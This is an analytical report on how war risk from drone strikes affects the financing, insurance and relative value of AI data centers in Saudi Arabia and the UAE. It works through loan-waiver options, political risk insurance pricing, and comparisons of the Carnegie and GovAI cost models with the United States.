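A bank might require $700 million of war cover when insurers will sell only $100 million. Many project loan agreements excuse the borrower from such a requirement if the insurance is unavailable on reasonable commercial terms, often after an independent insurance adviser has confirmed this. The borrower and the bank can still disagree about what is reasonable. A borrower that paid a 0.25% premium in January might call 5% unreasonable, and the bank could reply that the insurance is available and the borrower doesn't want to pay for it.

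If the cover is missing, someone has to bear the other $600 million. The table assumes a 2% chance each year that an attack destroys the whole building, a loan at 7% interest and shareholders who want a 12% return.

| What the bank does | Who bears the $600 million | Extra yearly cost to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Waives the requirement | Bank | None |
| Charges a wider spread | Bank | $12 million |
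| Cuts the loan to $100 million | Shareholders | Up to $30 million |
| Obtains a state guarantee | Government | $12 million, or less if subsidised |
| Refuses to lend | Nobody, unless someone else pays for the building | Not applicable |

The average yearly loss on the uninsured $600 million is 2%, or $12 million. Spread over a $700 million loan, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to the interest rate.

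A bank is more likely to waive the insurance requirement on an existing loan than on a new one. If the building is undamaged and the tenant is paying, declaring a default would leave the bank trying to sell a data center during a war. It might instead waive the requirement for six months and ask the borrower to check again whether insurance is available.

The wider spread works only while the danger is modest. If the chance of destruction is 5%, the bank needs another $30 million a year, which raises annual interest from $49 million to $79 million. A project that earns $80 million a year after running costs would have almost nothing left to repay the loan itself. The higher rate would make a default more likely even without a drone strike.

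More equity avoids that problem, but $600 million of shareholders' money at 12% costs $30 million a year more than borrowing the same amount at 7%. The shareholders might accept a little less than 12%, since a project with less debt is less likely to go bankrupt. They also need to have the money, and Aramco's $2.6 billion could fill a gap of this size at four such buildings.

A state guarantee requires no cash upfront, which may appeal to a government trying to spend less. But it can cost more later than it first appears, since one war could lead to claims on several guarantees at once.

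Infra's November loans are another form of state support, in which a government lender provides the money itself. One, for up to $293 million, will buy chips for about 25 megawatts. The other, for up to $373 million, will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to one gigawatt, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). Together, the loans equal 56% of the money in the January framework, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the framework's maximum of 250 megawatts of data centers.

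Infra's data center program also requires at least half of a project's capacity to be under contract or in advanced negotiation with tenants before it lends, according to Nexithon Technologies. Accepting advanced negotiation is lenient, since a tenant still negotiating can walk away after a missile strike. A commercial bank without war cover would probably want a signed lease.

### Political risk insurance after March

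A bank that couldn't get $600 million of war cover through the borrower might try to make up the shortfall with political risk insurance on its own loan, since many of these policies also cover political violence.

In early March it would have struggled, because underwriters had paused new political violence business, according to Abbott. They may have kept insuring loans against seizure or blocked payments, but data center lenders were newly worried about attacks.

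In May the broker WTW expected political risk insurance rates in the Gulf to rise by 20% to 30%, far less than the twentyfold rise in the price of war-damage cover. One reason for the difference is that political risk insurance also covers dangers that Iranian drone strikes don't make more likely, such as the Saudi government seizing a data center.

For example, suppose a policy cost 1% of the insured loan per year before the war, with 0.9% for seizure, blocked payments and broken contracts, and 0.1% for political violence. If the political violence part rose twentyfold and nothing else changed, the total would be 2.9%, nearly triple the old price.

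The length of the policy explains much of the rest. A war-damage policy usually lasts a year, so a buyer in April was paying for what insurers expected to be a very dangerous year. Political risk policies often last much longer, to match the loan. If an insurer sells a ten-year policy and expects the high political violence price to be right for the first year only, the average yearly rate is

$$0.9\% + \frac{2\% + 9 \times 0.1\%}{10} = 1.19\%.$$

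The lender pays 19% more than before the war. If the insurer expects two dangerous years, the rate is 1.38%, up 38%. WTW's forecast falls between the two. These prices are invented, but they show that a rise of 20% to 30% can be consistent with a twentyfold rise in the price of war-damage cover if insurers expect the danger to pass.

Political risk insurers may also pay fewer claims than war-damage insurers after the same attack. If a drone burns one hall, the owner can claim on its war-damage policy, but the bank may have no claim if the borrower keeps repaying the loan with income from its other halls or new money from shareholders. PIF and Aramco might well add money to protect Humain's reputation with future lenders.

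Some insurers may have kept the increase small by excluding political violence. If the lender above bought a policy without that cover, its rate could even fall from 1% to 0.9%, but it would have no protection against the war. WTW's forecast was also for the whole Gulf, not for AI data centers with American tenants, so it is a poor guide to what Humain's lenders would pay.

### What loan and bond prices can show

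The best evidence of how the war affected borrowing costs would be two loans to the same data center company, made before and after March 2026, with the same length, tenants and security. Humain's dealings with Infra come close, because the framework dates from January and the loans from November. But according to Nexithon Technologies, they have not disclosed the price or length of the November loans.

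A published rate would also be hard to interpret, because Infra is meant to lend where banks won't. Its head, Alsallom, said in January that some new infrastructure has risks or slow returns that do "not suit traditional commercial financing", according to GulfBase (2026). If Infra charged Humain the same rate in November as it would have in January, the war might not have made the loan riskier, or the Saudi state might have decided to absorb the extra risk. The rate on a loan to Khazna would be hard to interpret for a similar reason, since its lenders may expect Abu Dhabi to rescue it. We could learn more about private lenders from DataVolt's borrowing costs, but only for loans without state support.

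A common substitute is the sovereign spread, the extra interest that a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, usually the US Treasury for bonds in dollars. If the Saudi government fully guaranteed Humain's debt, the Saudi spread would be a good guide to the right price for the loan, because the bank would ultimately depend on the government for repayment. For an unguaranteed loan, the spread is closer to a minimum, because a government in financial trouble may raise taxes, restrict payments abroad or cancel contracts, all of which can hurt a data center's lenders.

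But a sovereign spread is a poor measure of the risk to a single building, because Saudi Arabia can lose a data center and still pay its bondholders. Suppose its spread rises by 0.2 percentage points after an attack. The bank in the earlier example needs an extra 1.7 points for its uninsured $600 million, so an estimate based on the sovereign spread would capture only about an eighth of the cost of war risk.

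The Saudi government's credit risk and the physical risk to data centers can move in opposite directions. A war that raises the price of oil may improve the finances of a government that can still export it, while making every building within range of Iranian drones riskier. Sovereign spreads also respond to how much the government is borrowing and to investors' appetite for emerging markets. A change in the Saudi spread would therefore not show how lenders view the risk of drone strikes on data centers.

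The average spread on data center loans can miss a pullback in lending, because a refused loan has no spread. Suppose that before the war banks would have lent to ten Gulf data centers at 2 percentage points above the benchmark. After the strikes they refuse the six most exposed and still charge the other four 2 points. The average spread on new loans is unchanged, although more than half the projects have lost their financing. Gavin's November account of tighter credit limits suggests that Gulf lenders were responding at least partly in this way, so the number and size of their loans would matter as much as the spread.

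## War risk in the costs of a UAE data center

A bank or cloud company can put its money into a data center in Texas instead of one in Abu Dhabi, so it has to consider how the war changes the comparison between the two. An estimate that Just Security published in late July 2026 assumes that the war delays a UAE data center by six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital cost every year. On those assumptions, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States.

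The article refers to a model that two of its authors had already published in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. The paper's "short war" scenario has the same three numbers and leaves a UAE site 1.7% behind an American one, so the July estimate repeats the June one and adds no independent evidence.

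The 1.7% is a difference in value, not in annual yield. If the American site is worth $10 billion to its owner, the UAE site is worth about $9.83 billion. Both would still be very profitable.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue in the paper that democracies should host more of the world's computing power and that the United States should not rely too heavily on the Gulf. This is a reason to check their assumptions, though it doesn't make their arithmetic wrong. They themselves call the war scenarios "highly uncertain."

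### How the Carnegie model works

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the model to value a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries. A hyperscaler builds it from scratch and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its income comes from selling computing time, and they assume that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10 and that customers use the chips 70% of the time. At full capacity, the site would take in nearly $200 million a month at first. In the model, the price then falls as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

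They subtract the cost of the building and chips, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes from that income. They do this for 12 years of operation, then add a terminal value (what the site is worth after those 12 years) of eight times its average yearly operating profit. They discount later income and costs by 6% a year after inflation, roughly a large technology company's cost of capital. The total, which they call the life cycle value, is about $10 billion for the American site.

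The $10 billion looks high for a site that costs about $4 billion, but it follows from the price of computing time. A rack of 72 chips earns

$$72 \times \$10 \times 0.7 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$4.4\text{ million}$$

in its first full year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the full capital cost of such a rack, including its share of the building, at $4.5 million, and its running costs at $190,000 a year. It also concludes that a data center can pay for itself in about a year at on-demand prices. If those prices fall faster than Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect, the site will be worth much less than $10 billion, and the same war costs will take a larger share of its value.

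Before the war, the UAE ranked first among the ten countries. Its 3.5% lead over the United States was worth about $350 million on a $10 billion site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the lead largely to speed. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States.

The two months probably explain only part of the lead. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American site $178 million, so two months should be worth about $120 million, a third of the lead. Taxes and cheaper buildings may account for much of the rest.

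The 22-month figure is also uncertain, because it comes largely from Epoch AI's analysis of one project, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the first two buildings there start running by mid-March 2027, they will have taken 22 months from the campus's unveiling, despite the war. Assuming a six-month delay may therefore be too pessimistic for a project with full state backing, though not for Pure DC, which was still waiting to commit new money.

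### Why a small charge can reverse the ranking

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compares the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States and finds similar totals. GovAI researcher Amelia Michael built the cost model, which assumes an older generation of Nvidia servers than the Carnegie model does. The UAE has cheaper building construction, but the United States has cheaper energy, contrary to the usual argument for building in the Gulf. The United States also has a better climate for cooling and an established data center industry.

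GovAI's result is compatible with the UAE's 3.5% lead in the Carnegie model. GovAI left out differences in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection, partly because the data were too scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the GovAI study in support of their view that the UAE has no substantial cost advantage.

The two places are so close that a small charge on one can change which is better, though the same charge would hardly matter if the UAE were 20% ahead. Spread over 12 years at a 6% discount rate, a $350 million lead is worth about $42 million a year, or just over 1% of the cost of a $4 billion site. Any annual war charge above that would put the UAE behind, even if construction finished on time and on budget. GovAI's figures show no clear lead for the UAE, so on those figures any war charge would put it behind.

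But the UAE's narrow lead over the United States is also smaller than the likely error in the estimates. Epoch AI updated Michael's model by changing the servers, the size of the site and some cost inputs, which lowered the estimated yearly cost of an American data center by 21%, from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt. A 100-megawatt site would then cost about $850 million a year, and war insurance of $20 million a year would add only 2.4%. We have some confidence that war costs push the UAE down the ranking, but much less that they push it below the United States.

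### The calculation, step by step

A simple version of the calculation needs the cost of the site, the cost of a delay and a way to convert yearly payments into a single sum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for everything except the computing equipment. That is $4.4 billion for 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus works out at $3.8 billion, so $4 billion is a reasonable round figure. If the costs are split in the same proportions, about $1.3 billion of that is for the building, power and cooling.

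Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that finishing six months late costs an American site $353 million, and say that the results are similar in other countries. A loss of that size would almost exactly cancel the UAE's $350 million advantage over the United States.

Next, a 10% rise in non-computing costs adds $130 million. The owner pays it near the start, so it needs little discounting.

Insurance at 0.5% of $4 billion costs $20 million a year. Twelve yearly payments are worth

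$$\$20\text{ million} \times \frac{1-1.06^{-12}}{0.06} \approx \$20\text{ million} \times 8.38 \approx \$168\text{ million}$$

today. The table adds up the three changes and does the same for the paper's "prolonged war", in which the delay is a year, non-computing costs rise 20% and insurance costs 1% of the capital cost.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $353 million | $543 million |
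| Higher construction costs | $130 million | $260 million |
| War insurance | $168 million | $335 million |
| Total loss | $651 million | $1,138 million |
| UAE compared with US, simple version | 3.0% behind | 7.9% behind |
| UAE compared with US, Carnegie model | 1.7% behind | 7.8% behind |

The close match for the prolonged war is partly luck, because the simple version ignores taxes and starts discounting the premiums from the day the site opens. The larger gap for the short war probably comes from the delay. The Carnegie model discounts cash flows by whole years, so an extra month can move billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year and change the result sharply. This is why a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a one-year delay. With exactly half the one-year figure, the simple version would put the UAE 2.2% behind.

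Delay hurts the UAE's position most in both scenarios. In the short war, the other two changes alone cost $298 million, and the UAE keeps a lead of about $50 million. With a three-month delay, which seems closer to the actual delay at the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE falls 1.3% behind. An 18-month delay would put it more than 5% behind even if insurance and construction cost no more than before the war.

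Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an hour of computing sells for the same price everywhere, so neither scenario accounts for customers paying less in the UAE. They find that 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%. If the effect is the same in reverse, a 2% discount to customers would eliminate almost all of the UAE's pre-war lead. A 3% discount would cost the owner about as much as the delay, the construction costs and the insurance combined in the short-war scenario.

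A discount of that size is plausible. Customers who saw Amazon lose data in the UAE might want lower prices, or might pay to keep a second copy of their work in another country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared cloud prices for an older generation of chips in January 2026, most of the countries were within a 10% band. That band is narrow enough for a rough model, but much wider than the difference between the UAE and the United States.

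### What 0.5% would buy

The 0.5% is a share of the site's capital cost, not of a policy's limit.

At the 5% rate that Joe Peiser of Aon quoted in April, $20 million a year would buy a limit of $400 million. That is a tenth of the value of a $4 billion site and four times the $100 million that Peiser thought was the most a developer could get. A $100 million limit would cost the owner $5 million a year. In the prolonged war, 1% of the site's value, or $40 million a year, would buy a limit of $800 million at the same rate.

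Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite this price, along with the lower limits on offer. They also quote the chief executive of the American power company Constellation, who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Constellation sells electricity to data centers in the United States, so he had an interest in the comparison, but the question was fair. Just Security describes the three assumptions as "relatively conservative", which is clearly true of the insurance assumption if the aim is to cover the whole site.

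The 0.5% is easier to defend as an average over the model's 12 years of operation, because war insurance may be expensive for only a few of them. If the owner could insure all $4 billion, and paid 5% in the first year and the pre-war rate of 0.25% after that, the average cost after discounting would be about 0.8% of the capital cost a year. Two years at 5% would raise it to 1.3%. A site approved today would also take about two years to build, and the war could be over before the most valuable equipment arrives.

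0.5% could be about right for a short war if the missing insurance becomes available again before the site opens. It is too low for an owner who expects several more years like 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 1% for that case, but even 1% is enough only if insurance becomes much cheaper or the owner leaves most of the site uninsured at no cost.

### How to count the uninsured part

A complete calculation also has to include the damage that the owner would pay for out of its own funds, and there are two common ways to do this.

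The first is to subtract the expected loss. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a strike that does $1 billion of damage to the $4 billion site, and the owner has a $100 million policy. The yearly war charge is

$$C = P + p(D - L),$$

where *P* is the premium, *p* the yearly chance of a strike, *D* the damage and *L* the limit. Here that is

$$\$5\text{ million} + 0.03 \times (\$1{,}000\text{ million} - \$100\text{ million}) = \$32\text{ million},$$

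or 0.8% of the site's cost. The owner never receives a bill for the $27 million of expected losses. In most years nothing happens, and once in a while the owner loses $900 million.

The second way is to leave the cash flows unchanged and demand a higher return. Suppose the same site is expected to bring in $600 million a year for 12 years after running costs, before allowing for strikes. Discounted at 6%, that income is worth about $5.03 billion. Subtracting $27 million a year from the income lowers its value by $226 million. Raising the discount rate to about 6.9% instead lowers it by about the same amount.

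An owner who subtracts $27 million a year and also discounts at 6.9% counts the same risk twice. The value then falls by $442 million, nearly double the true expected cost. This error is easy to make when different people prepare different parts of a project's accounts. An engineer may budget for war damage while the finance department raises the required return because the Gulf has become dangerous. A wider loan spread can also cause double counting if the bank is charging for a loss that the owner has already subtracted.

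Some owners have a reason to raise the required return a little as well as subtract the expected loss. If losing $900 million would bankrupt a developer, the expected loss understates its risk, and it can reasonably demand a higher return. The increase should cover only the danger of bankruptcy, because the expected loss has already been subtracted. It should be close to zero for Amazon or a Gulf state fund, which could easily survive the loss.

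Subtracting the expected loss is usually clearer than raising the discount rate, because the owner has to state a probability and an amount of damage, which other people can dispute. A higher discount rate also gives misleading results when the danger is temporary, because it reduces the value of income in year 12 as if the war were still going on. Subtracting $27 million every year has the same problem, but the owner can stop subtracting it after the expected end of the war.

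Another method is to charge 5% on the entire $4 billion, as if insurance were available for all of it. That gives $200 million a year, which is almost certainly too much. An insurer would normally charge a much lower rate for the last $100 million of cover than for the first, because the last pays out only if the whole site is destroyed, while the first pays out after nearly any serious strike.

The next table shows how each treatment changes the comparison. Every row includes the 10% rise in non-computing construction costs, and a minus sign means the UAE site is worth less than the American one.

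| War charge | Yearly cost | UAE lead if built on time | UAE lead if six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million policy, uninsured losses ignored | $5 million | $178 million | −$175 million |
| Carnegie's short-war assumption | $20 million | $52 million | −$301 million |
| $100 million policy plus expected losses | $32 million | −$48 million | −$401 million |
| 5% on the full value | $200 million | −$1,457 million | −$1,810 million |

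If the site opens six months late, the United States is the better choice whatever the owner assumes about insurance. If it opens on time, the UAE is better when the owner counts only the premium, but the United States is narrowly better when the owner also counts expected uninsured losses. Including those losses is better founded, although a difference of $48 million is far too small to decide where to put a $4 billion building.

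The 3% chance of a strike is also an illustration. An owner who thought it was 2% would expect to lose $18 million a year, and the UAE would again have a slight advantage if the site opened on time.

### Why landlords have more to lose

The Carnegie model describes a hyperscaler that owns the chips and sells the computing time. A landlord such as Pure DC earns far less per megawatt. The consultancy McKinsey puts typical rents for large leases at $150 to $200 per kilowatt per month, or $180 million to $240 million a year for 100 megawatts.

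If each owner could insure everything it owns at 5% a year, the hyperscaler would pay $200 million a year on its $4 billion site, about one month's revenue when the chips are new. The landlord would pay $65 million a year on a $1.3 billion building, or 27% to 36% of its rent. That could easily wipe out the landlord's profit. McKinsey estimates that large leases normally earn shareholders about 13% to 18% a year.

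The landlord could ask the tenant to pay the premium, and a hyperscaler might be able to afford it at these prices. But the tenant would still face the risk to its own chips. The war could therefore stop a private landlord from building in Abu Dhabi while the same site remained worthwhile for a company that owned both the building and everything in it.

### What the models leave out

Both models compare a site in the UAE with one in the United States and assume that a company could build at either. A company that has run out of American sites with electricity may instead have to choose between building in Abu Dhabi and waiting. If $4 billion of spending produces $10 billion of value, the company would want to build in both countries, provided it could get enough chips and power.

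Power shortages could also delay an American data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that in 2024, new power plants above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval of their grid connection requests. Their 24-month estimate for an American data center also assumes a favourable location such as Texas. If a power shortage also delayed the American site by six months, it would lose $353 million, and the UAE site would again be about $180 million ahead in the short-war scenario. The United States falls from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking if its data center is delayed by an extra year and there are no war costs in the Gulf.

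American developers can sometimes avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models American sites that run on gas or on solar panels and batteries. It finds that the value of starting earlier outweighs differences in the cost of energy, which supports the Carnegie result. An American developer can therefore afford to pay a lot for a generator that lets it start sooner, so Abu Dhabi's appeal during a war depends partly on how many gas turbines and batteries are available in Texas.

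The war calculation also leaves out state support. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount every country's cash flows at 6%, the cost of capital for a large American technology company, but the owner in Abu Dhabi may be a state-backed company such as G42. If its shareholders accepted 5%, the $600 million a year in the earlier example would be worth another $288 million, more than enough to cover the $226 million of expected war losses. GovAI found no cost advantage that would explain hyperscalers' interest in the UAE, so it lists subsidies among the possible reasons.

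GovAI also suggests that companies may build in the UAE to hedge against delays at home or to win other business there. The US Department of Commerce (2025) presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a regional platform from which American cloud companies could serve the "Global South". A company might accept a site worth 1.7% less if it brought a large government contract, and a government might accept a much bigger loss to keep advanced computing within its borders. After the attacks, the Baker Institute (2026), a policy research centre at Rice University in Texas, still expected the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. This is compatible with the Carnegie result, because a country can be an important host without being the cheapest.

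The models also treat a destroyed chip as a financial loss, but the owner may not be able to replace it quickly. Suppose the $1 billion strike in the earlier example shuts down a quarter of the site for a year. At the initial price of computing time, the owner loses close to $50 million of revenue a month, or up to $600 million over the year. With a 3% yearly chance of a strike, that adds $18 million to the average annual cost and raises the war charge from $32 million to $50 million. The higher charge is 1.25% of the site's cost, which is enough on its own to eliminate the UAE's pre-war lead.

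The owner would spend less on electricity while the halls were closed, and the price of computing time falls as chips age, so $18 million is towards the high end for a one-year outage. But repairs could take longer than a year. McKinsey reports that the wait for generators, chillers, transformers and switchgear has more than doubled since 2019 and in some cases exceeds three years. A developer can order this equipment long before a new site needs it, but after a strike the owner needs it immediately and may have to wait behind earlier orders, unless it has kept spares or can take equipment from another project.

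Chips might be even harder to get. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, the 2025 agreement between the UAE and the United States gave G42 a quota of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth and American companies would get the rest. A 100-megawatt site holds roughly 50,000 chips, so replacing a quarter of them would take an eighth of G42's own yearly share. The July export rule may have made the quota irrelevant, but Nvidia would still need to have chips available. A company training a new model could fall months behind its competitors while it waited for chips, and war insurance would not normally cover that loss.
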